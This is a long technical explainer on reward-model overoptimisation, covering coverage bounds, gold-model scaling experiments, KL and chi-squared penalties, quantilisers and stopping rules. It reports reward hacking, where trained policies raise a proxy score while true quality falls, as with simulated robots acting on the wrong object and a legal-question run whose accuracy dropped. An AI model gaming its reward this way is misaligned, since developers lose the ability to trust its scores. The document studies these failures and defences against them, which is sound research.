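With pessimism, the data need not cover the bad options, but it must still cover the good ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for a language model that answers a single prompt. The search can draw answers from a reference model and see how a reward model scores them. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers from the reference model. For any other policy, let C be the average, over that policy's answers, of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If a policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer once in 100 attempts, the policy's C is 100.

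They show that for any reference model, any search method and any C from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case with this ε in which the search's regret is at least ¼√(C·ε²). This regret is relative to some policy whose coefficient is at most C.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the reference model gives answer A once in 100 attempts and answer B otherwise, and the reward model scores both at 0.5. B's true value is 0.5, but A's may be either 0.6 or 0.4. In both cases the average squared error is 0.1²/100, so ε is 0.01. A search that chooses A with probability q loses 0.1 × (1 − q) if A is better than B and 0.1 × q if A is worse. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show which loss applies, and whatever q is, one of the two losses is at least 0.05.

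The full proof uses a reward model that gives every answer the same score. With that reward model, a search that moves far from the reference model may favour bad answers, while a search that stays close may miss a good answer that the reference model rarely gives.

With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.025 when C = 100 and 0.25 when C = 10,000. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.25 is a quarter of the scale, although the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers is a hundredth of it. To keep the bound at 0.025 when C = 10,000, the reward model would have to be ten times as accurate. The bound grows with C because an answer with a probability of 1/C can have an error of ε√C without raising the average squared error above ε².

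Huang and colleagues also give a pessimistic method whose regret is always within a constant factor of this limit. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the highest scorer, can do worse. The limit describes the worst case when the designer knows only the average squared error. The researchers note that a better measure of a reward model's quality may exist, and a designer who knows more about the errors may be able to guarantee less regret.

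Poor coverage increases the loss more when no single score can represent people's preferences, for instance when they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proves that the unavoidable loss then grows in proportion to C rather than √C, so going from C = 100 to C = 10,000 multiplies the loss by 100 instead of 10. The relevant C is also stricter, because covering just one good policy is not enough to keep it low.

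### Ranking instead of predicting values

These bounds use errors in predicted values. Lyu and colleagues instead bound the ranking error, their term for the probability that the model scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse one. A design is near-optimal if its true value is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

Accurate values imply accurate rankings if the gap in true value is large enough. To misrank two designs whose true values differ by γ, a model must be wrong by at least γ/2 on one of them. But accurate values are a demanding way to get the ranking right when γ is small, and this is the basis of Lyu and colleagues' argument for training on rankings directly. They prove two bounds, each of which holds with high probability:

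- For a model trained on rankings, the ranking error is at most the error on the training pairs, plus terms for the model's flexibility and the limited amount of data, plus a term for the difference between the training pairs and the pairs that matter.
- For a model trained to predict values, the ranking error is at most 8/γ² times the sum of the squared error on the training data and similar terms for flexibility and limited data.

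If γ is 0.1, the factor 8/γ² is 800. The authors conclude that training on rankings is provably better when γ is small and the training pairs are not too different from the ones that matter.

The theorems are weaker evidence than this suggests. Both give upper limits, and a method with a higher limit may still make fewer errors. The limit for value prediction has no term for unfamiliar designs, because its proof treats the training data as an equal mixture of near-optimal and worse designs. Real data may contain no near-optimal designs. If true value varies smoothly, some designs just inside the tolerance are worth almost the same as some just outside it, so γ is zero and the second limit is infinite.

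Lyu and colleagues first tested models on the Branin function, a standard two-variable test problem with three equally good optima, training them only on the worst 60% of a set of designs. The model trained to predict values flattened the surface and missed some of the good regions. Their own method, which trains mostly on pairs of a top design in the data and a worse one, recovered all three optima. All the methods they tested misranked more designs as the distance from the training data grew.

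They then ran five tasks from *Design-Bench*, where their method had the best average rank of the seven methods they tabulated, 1.6 against 2.6 for an earlier ranking method. On eight-letter DNA sequences, the best sequence in the training data scored 0.44, where 1 is the score of the best known sequence. Their method found one that scored 0.99, and methods that don't use rankings scored between 0.81 and 0.98. On superconductors, the ranking methods scored 0.51 and the best of the others 0.50, a difference well within the variation between runs. Each score counts only the best of 128 proposed designs, so it is useful to a laboratory that can test them all but is little evidence about the risk of using the model's top choice untested.

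Ranking error, like average squared error, is an average, so it can be low even when the model overscores a rare design that a thorough search would find.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about language models. They measure how often a reward model ranks two answers from the reference model in the wrong order. If such mistakes are rare, a well-tuned search has a high win rate, meaning its answers usually beat ordinary ones. But rare mistakes do not guarantee low regret in true reward, because an answer that loses a comparison lowers the win rate by the same amount whether it is slightly worse or disastrous.

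Training on comparisons also has drawbacks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study the case where designers have a numerical rating for each answer and can train on either the ratings or the differences between them. If a hard prompt lowers the ratings of all its answers equally, taking differences removes that effect, which has no bearing on which answer is best. But taking differences can also make the estimates noisier. For linear models, the better approach depends on how large the prompt effects are and how much the features vary between answers to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues still need coverage to turn either kind of accuracy into a limit on regret.

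### Average loss and valid error bars

The guarantees for policies limit only the average loss, so they do not rule out the rare disastrous output discussed earlier. For a single design, the 2ε bound limits the loss on each choice, but it requires a limit on the model's largest error, which the designer of a complex model rarely has.

Pessimism also requires valid error bars. Jin and colleagues require that, with high probability, the error bars hold for all situations and actions *at once*, which is much harder than being right about each one separately. Suppose a designer tries each of 1,000 equally good arms the same number of times and subtracts two standard errors from every estimate. About 23 of the reduced estimates will still be too high, and the search will choose the highest. On average, the top estimate starts 3.2 standard errors too high, as in the earlier example of selection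 among 1,000 candidates, so it is still 1.2 standard errors too high after the subtraction. To be 95% sure that no reduced estimate is too high, the designer would have to subtract nearly four standard errors.

Adjusting for the number of candidates doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Jin and colleagues give a formula for error bars that are valid when the problem is linear in known features. The bars are wide in directions where the data vary little, and they shrink as data accumulate. If a designer applied this kind of formula to the line fitted between x = 0 and x = 1, the error bars at x = 10 would keep narrowing as measurements were added, but the prediction there would still be wrong by 90.

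## Measuring where the score and the truth part

Developers usually judge a proxy by its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data, kept back for testing. This measures accuracy on the inputs a search starts from, not those it ends at. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret. But a reward model with a low test error can still produce a policy with high regret, and how low the error must be to prevent this depends on the search. By the coverage argument above, a policy with C = 10,000 can turn a typical error of 0.01 into one of 1.

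Held-out accuracy is also an average, so it can hide poor accuracy on the highest-scoring answers. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Bai and colleagues that a reward model became worse at predicting which of two answers people preferred as the answers' scores rose. A developer can check for this by calculating accuracy separately for high-scoring held-out pairs, though these pairs still come from the original distribution.

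A more direct test is to run the intended search and measure what it finds:

1. Choose several strengths of search, such as best-of-N with N = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, or successive checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run.
2. At each strength, run the search on the same prompts and take a random sample of its outputs.
3. Obtain true values for the sample from a source that does not use the proxy.
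4. Plot the average proxy score and the average true value against the distance from the reference distribution.

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference distribution is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The standard formula for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Overoptimisation begins at the distance where the true score starts to fall while the proxy score is still rising.

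The test can require many true values. If they vary between outputs with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of 800 outputs each has a standard error of 0.05, so the test can just detect a fall of 0.1. The source of true values must also detect the failures that matter. *CriticHack* (2026) describes simulated robots that learned to act on the wrong object because the reward model's score depended on the task but not on which object the instruction named. Neither the reward model's overall accuracy nor the policy's success rate after optimisation revealed this failure.

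### The gold-model experiment

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran this test systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

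The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with two formulas:

- Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies. A larger α makes the initial rise faster, and a larger β makes the fall start earlier. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

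The table shows results from the best-of-N formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a proxy score that rises as 1.2d.

| N | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.8 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 4.8 | 0 |

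The slope of the gold curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where its height is α²/(4β) = 1. A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. Stopping at a distance e from the peak lowers the gold score by βe², so small mistakes have little effect. For example, drawing 1,000 answers instead of 147 lowers the score by only 0.05.

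For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is much more sensitive to β than the best-of-N peak is. Halving β doubles the distance to the best-of-N peak, but if α/β starts at 2, it moves the reinforcement learning peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and fell more slowly. More data helped too, though α and β did not follow a clean formula as the data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out error withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of size or amount of data. Held-out error may therefore help predict how well a proxy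 withstands optimisation when the proxies being compared share an architecture and a source of data.

The experiment included only two sizes of policy, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

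Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extrapolation. They prove that errors could not cause it if the errors and the true values were independent and both normally distributed. But rare large errors among familiar outputs could cause it, as in the earlier example where one candidate in 10,000 was badly overscored, so we cannot identify the cause from the curve alone.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment cannot detect any error it shares with the proxy. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers and a description of a pothole highest out of 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, 0.55 against 0.48.

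### Results with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proposed the missing scaling law for dataset size. Suppose true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference distribution can gain at most σ√(2K), even if its designer knows every true value. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and contains no information about the rest, which limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller limit applies, so there is little to gain from letting K grow much beyond log(pM), which increases by only about 2.3 nats when the dataset becomes ten times larger.

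Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak gold score each time. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to say which fits better. In tests on the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better when the labels had no noise. The theory's upper bound levels off, which explains why gains slow down but not why the true value falls. They selected or reweighted answers from the reference model rather than training a policy.

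The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found it in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

Researchers also use the experiment to compare methods. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used it to test groups of reward models. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) report peak gold scores of 1.43 for their own method and 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A peak score is what a method achieves if the developer stops optimising at the right moment, which the developer cannot identify without true values.

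The true value sometimes starts falling almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a 476-step run that trained a language model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. Training software often logs the average per token (a word or part of one), and if it did so here, a 300-token answer would have been about 2 nats from the reference distribution. Before borrowing a limit from another experiment, developers need to know whether each figure is per token or per answer.

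### Reward models that fail with a fresh policy

A good result from one policy does not show that a reward model is safe for another. McKinney and colleagues trained reward models for simulated robots in the usual way, alternating between collecting comparisons of a policy's behaviour and training the policy on the updated reward. They then froze each reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

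In HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-legged robot learns to run, training the original policy for longer improved it but made the fresh policies worse, with the number of comparisons fixed at 2,000. The likely reason is that a well-trained policy rarely behaves badly, so the comparisons contained little information about bad behaviour or how to get from bad to good. A fresh policy starts with random movements, and the reward model had been trained on few examples of these.

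In a grid world with two rooms, the original policies mostly stayed in the rewarded room, so the data included little about the other one, and the reward models gave some places there falsely high scores. Some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with close to zero true reward. Averaging five reward models removed these failures. In a simpler grid, training the original policy for longer did not harm the fresh policies, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general. The tasks were all small, but the experiments give a good reason to repeat the test whenever someone reuses a reward model with a different policy or starting point.

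### What benchmark scores predict

Running the full test on every reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose one by its score on a public benchmark. Most benchmarks measure how often the model ranks a preferred answer above the rejected ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores tracked results after best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, the scores helped identify poor reward models, but models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all gave similar results. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and policy were built from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on a different range of prompts. The contrast between the two methods makes sense because reinforcement learning can move much further from the reference model's own answers.

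Other experiments found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

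This is partly because some errors matter much less than others. Shang and colleagues analyse policy gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning that makes answers more likely if they score above the policy's current average. If a bad answer gets the wrong score but stays below that average, training generally still makes it less likely. Some errors even help. In one of their simulations, the best answer was worth 1, a more common mediocre answer 0.8 and the rest −1. Training on these true values got stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time, while wrongly scoring that answer −1 led the policy directly to the best one. A measure of accuracy that ignores errors below the policy's average usually correlated better with training results, but the correlations remained weak.

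There is also a proof that errors on answers the starting policy rarely gives have little effect. But it covers only a limited training time, and the maximum probability those answers can have under the starting policy shrinks exponentially as that time grows. It therefore offers little reassurance about a long search.

A reward model can also give poor results without being exploited. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. After a fixed number of training steps, the policy may therefore be worse than one trained with a less accurate model whose scores vary more. This variation depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can suit every policy.

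Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, chose metrics by checking which ones predicted human preferences after real training runs. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found that comparing each correct solution with many wrong ones predicted the optimised policy's results well, whereas the original RewardBench predicted them only weakly. Any fixed set of answers still omits those a particular search will produce, and *EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers must test a reward model on answers generated during optimisation.

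### When to stop

A developer who has measured the true value at several checkpoints can keep the one that measured highest. Choosing a checkpoint this way means its measurement will be too high on average, so the developer should then measure new outputs from it.

A developer can also find the peak in one run and stop later runs at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this can work across policies of different sizes. Reusing the stopping point is risky if the reward model, the amount of data or the search method has changed.

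Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for stopping optimisation that provably does so before the true reward falls. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Optimisation first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

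Suppose the search is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, so that its proxy gain per unit of movement is cos φ times the maximum. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is at an angle of φ + θ to the movement. The true reward is then certain to rise only if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is at most 30°, that means stopping when the gain falls below half its maximum.

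Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments. Without it, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall.

The developer must know an upper limit on the angle θ in advance. The search stops too early if the limit is too high, and the rule may give no protection if it is too low. Accuracy on familiar data is not enough to establish the limit, because θ depends on the proxy's errors across all situations and actions, including those without data. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from what is known about the learning method and the amount of data, or directly from costly true values such as expert judgements. The rule also needs the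 policy's frequencies, which take substantial resources to estimate in a large environment.

### Signs of exploitation without true values

When true values are slow to obtain, developers can watch for indirect signs to decide when to measure them. The most familiar sign is answer length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training against one with 72 billion kept lengths much more stable. In the legal experiment, answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon, while accuracy on a larger test set fell by 43 percentage points over the whole run.

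| Sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Answers become longer or more elaborate | Longer answers can be better, and exploitation need not change length |
| The same phrase appears in answers to unrelated prompts, like the apologies described earlier | A repeated phrase may be harmless, and a policy can exploit several patterns at once |
| Proxy scores exceed every score in the training data | Real improvements can do this too, and an overrated output can score within the old range |
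| KL divergence grows quickly | Some changes affect neither score nor true value, while a small, well-aimed change can do harm |
| The policy's internal activations shift, a sign proposed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | Activations also shift when a policy genuinely improves |
| A second reward model disagrees with the first | Either model may be wrong, and they may agree because they share an error |

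Developers often respond to a warning sign by penalising it, for example by subtracting points for length. The search may then raise the score another way, and length no longer serves as a warning.

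## Limiting how far the search may go

A designer who knows that a proxy fails far from its training data can restrict the search instead of changing the proxy. The designer usually starts from a reference distribution, such as an untuned language model's answers or a family of known proteins, and limits how much the search can raise any output's probability above its reference level. An output that was rare in the reference distribution then stays fairly rare, however highly the proxy scores it. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the change, and some measures leave gaps that a search can exploit.

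### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as probable as it was under the reference model, because the answer has only one chance to appear in each of the N draws. By the coverage argument, the reward model's typical error on the returned answers is therefore at most √N times its typical error on answers sampled from the reference model.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a limit on regret. Let ε be the typical error on ordinary answers, R the largest possible reward and C the coverage coefficient of the policy that the developer hopes to match. If N is large enough compared with C · log(R/ε), the regret is at most a constant times

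R · C · log(R/ε)/N + ε√N

The first term reflects the risk of drawing too few good answers and shrinks as N grows, while the second reflects the reward model's errors and grows with N. The table uses C = 4, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignores the constant.

| N | Too few good answers | Reward model's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 240 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
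| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At N = 10,000 the bound is as large as the full range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing. Regret in real searches may be much smaller than the bound, but Huang and colleagues construct cases where it grows like ε√N, apart from logarithmic factors. In other cases, no choice of N brings the regret much below ε^(2/3), which is 0.046 here, though a better method could reach about 0.01.

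Best-of-N has this weakness because the developer needs a large N to find good answers but a small N to avoid the reward model's worst errors, and the best compromise may differ from prompt to prompt. However, a well-chosen N gets close to the lowest possible regret if the policy it is compared against never makes any answer much more probable than the reference model does.

### A sampler with a χ² penalty

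In Huang and colleagues' own method, one parameter, β, sets how cautious the search is, and another, N, sets how much computation it may use. The method aims for the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference model. This divergence equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's own coverage coefficient, so the method directly penalises C, which limits how much the reward model's errors can grow.

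The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by a weight, max(0, (score − λ)/β). Answers that score below the cut-off λ get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. The sampler works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the average weight of these answers is 1.
3. Calculate the largest weight any answer could have, M = (R − λ)/β.
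4. Draw fresh answers one at a time and accept each with probability weight/M.
5. Return the first accepted answer, or one more fresh draw if N answers pass without an acceptance.

Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers score 0.5, 9% score 0.7 and 1% score 1. With β = 0.01, the cut-off is 0.63 and the three weights are 0, 7 and 37. As the number of draws grows, the sampler's chance of returning a top-scoring answer approaches 37%, and its chance of returning one that scores 0.7 approaches 63%. Best-of-1,000 would return a top-scoring answer almost every time, which is bad if that score is a mistake.

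The regret is at most a constant times ε√C + βC + ε²/β, as long as N is at least roughly R/β. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the best β is 0.005 and the three terms add up to 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the best N in the table. But the developer may not know C or ε, and may therefore choose β badly. A β ten times too large or too small raises the total to 0.22, about the same as well-tuned best-of-N.

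In experiments on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the researchers used the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the reference and allowed both methods up to 8,192 draws. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the χ² sampler raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. The comparison favours the sampler, because the researchers reported its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect that the methods often perform similarly because answers to these problems are either right or wrong, which suits best-of-N. The sampler's main benefit may therefore be protection against a bad reward model.

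### The KL penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model more often use a KL penalty. They look for the policy that maximises

average proxy reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

With a KL penalty, the solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). This factor grows exponentially with the score, so a single overrated answer can receive most of the probability much more easily than under the χ² penalty. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that in some problems no β gives the KL penalty a guarantee as good as the χ² penalty's.

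Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a larger gap when the proxy score has no upper limit. They treat the score as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, as with a power law such as 1/x³. If the scores of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

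One can construct such a policy by raising the total probability of all answers that score above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these answers scores at least t, so the average score rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. The table shows the divergence for c = 10 with a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed distribution of scores.

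| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL cost if the share was 1/t³ | KL cost if the share was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the true values are light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model cannot have a much higher average true value, so nearly all of its gain comes from error. A χ² penalty would reflect the change. In the heavy-tailed column, the coverage coefficient rises from 10,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

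The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, the score and the KL divergence will more likely both keep growing, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about a fixed limit on KL divergence, where they expect a search to make ordinary answers worse in exchange for more extreme errors on a few. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

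With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, the result reverses. If the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then raises the average true value without limit. Both conditions matter. Suppose true values are standard normal and the score is exact, except that candidates worth between −1 and 1 get an additional normal error with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But the noisy middling candidates eventually outscore the good ones, and as the bar for selection rises, the average true value of the candidates that pass it levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the noisy candidates those worth close to 1 are the likeliest to pass.)

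Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by the chatbot Llama 2. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, the researchers also used an adversarial search to find strings that the larger model overrated. Llama 2 would almost never produce the best string they found, whose log-probability was −1,340. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2. Its average reward would rise by only 0.019, based on the scores printed in the paper (the paper states 0.026). A policy with the same KL divergence could raise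 the average reward far more by keeping only the best-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama 2's answers.

This is good news about those two models, though a better search might still find the heavy tail. But light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value would not make it fall, so the overoptimisation curves from the gold-model experiment remain unexplained. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that errors and true values are not independent, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason training on reward models has worked as well as it has.

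### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits the search without assuming anything about the proxy's errors. *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) summarises Jessica Taylor's proposal, in which the quantiliser ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For example, if the reference distribution gives each action the probability that a person would take it, a 0.01-quantiliser picks an action a person might take from the best-scoring 1% of that distribution.

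A quantiliser makes each action in the top fraction 1/q times as probable as before and every other action impossible, except that an action on the boundary falls in between. So if γ(a) is the reference probability of action a, the quantiliser's probability P(a) is at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. The expected harm is the sum of P(a)c(a) over all actions, which is at most 1/q times the sum of γ(a)c(a). This guarantees that a 0.01-quantiliser does at most 100 times the expected harm of the reference distribution. If people cause some disaster once in a million actions, the quantiliser causes it at most once in 10,000.

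This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or how wrong the proxy is about it. Quantilisers also get the highest expected score of any rule that satisfies it. Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q, but its average score is a little lower. For N = 100, its choice averages about the 99th percentile of the reference distribution's scores, compared with the 99.5th for a 0.01-quantiliser.

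How well this works depends on how q compares with the frequency of errors. In the earlier example, true values were standard normal and one candidate in 10,000 scored 10 too high. A 0.01-quantiliser picks an overscored candidate only 1% of the time, and its choices have an average true value of about 2.6. With q = 0.0001, it picks only overscored candidates, and their average true value is 0.

MIRI notes that the guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution and that it weakens when the system makes many decisions. With q = 1/8, one decision can make a harmful action eight times as probable, two can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times as probable, and 20 can make a harmful sequence about 10¹⁸ times as probable. If the harms of separate actions add up, the expected total still rises at most eightfold, but many plans are harmful only as a whole. Quantilising whole plans restores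 the bound but requires a reference distribution over whole plans.

A weakness remains when ordinary actions do a lot of both harm and good. Suppose human actions do 5 units of harm and 6 of good on average. A 0.1-quantiliser could do up to 50 units of harm, and the guarantee does not ensure that the good would increase in proportion.

### Designing within a model of plausible objects

For proteins or molecules, the reference distribution can be a generative model, meaning a model trained to produce new examples like those in a dataset. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, train one on the same sequences as the proxy. They then ask what that model's sequences would look like if it produced only those that meet a target, such as a fluorescence above some level. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a design x given the target S is

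p(x | S) = P(S | x) · p(x) / P(S)

Here p(x) comes from the generative model, and P(S | x) is the proxy's estimate of the probability that x meets the target. Since P(S | x) is at most 1, no design becomes more than 1/P(S) times as probable as it was under p(x). The formula therefore gives the same protection as a quantiliser with q = P(S). A more ambitious target lowers P(S), which loosens the limit.

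Sampling from this distribution directly is impractical, because almost none of the generative model's designs will meet an ambitious target. The method approaches the target in stages:

1. Copy the generative model. The copy is the search model, and the original stays fixed.
2. Draw designs from the search model and predict each one's value with the proxy.
3. Set a temporary target at a high percentile of those predictions.
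4. Weight each design by the proxy's probability that it meets the temporary target, times its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the search model.
5. Retrain the search model on the weighted designs, then repeat from step 2 with a higher target.

The ratio in step 4 limits how far the search moves from the original model. If the search model produces a design 1,000 times as often as the original model would, the design counts for a thousandth as much in the next round. Some other methods limit only how far the search model can move in each round, so many small moves can add up to a large one.

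Brookes and colleagues first tested this on a curve with two peaks. A neural network trained on half the range kept rising where the true curve fell to zero, so the network's maximum was a bad choice. The most probable design under the conditional distribution lay near a real peak.

They then compared eight methods on protein fluorescence. They fitted a separate model to real measurements and treated its predictions as the true values for every sequence. They trained the proxies on 5,000 sequences from the bottom fifth by that measure. The three methods without any reference distribution ended in regions where the proxy's predictions were unreliable, even though two of them took the proxy's uncertainty into account. Conditioning by adaptive sampling found the sequences with the highest true values. Each method had only three runs per proxy, and the model that supplied the true values may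 be smoother than real proteins are.

### When the reference is itself a learned model

Generative models can also be wrong about unfamiliar inputs. Brookes and colleagues saw no such failures in their own experiments but acknowledge that other researchers had found them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that these failures undermine the KL penalty when the reference model is trained to imitate people whose behaviour the designer trusts.

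A policy can stay close to a good imitator of trusted people, as measured by KL divergence, and still be far from the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still good, since the KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

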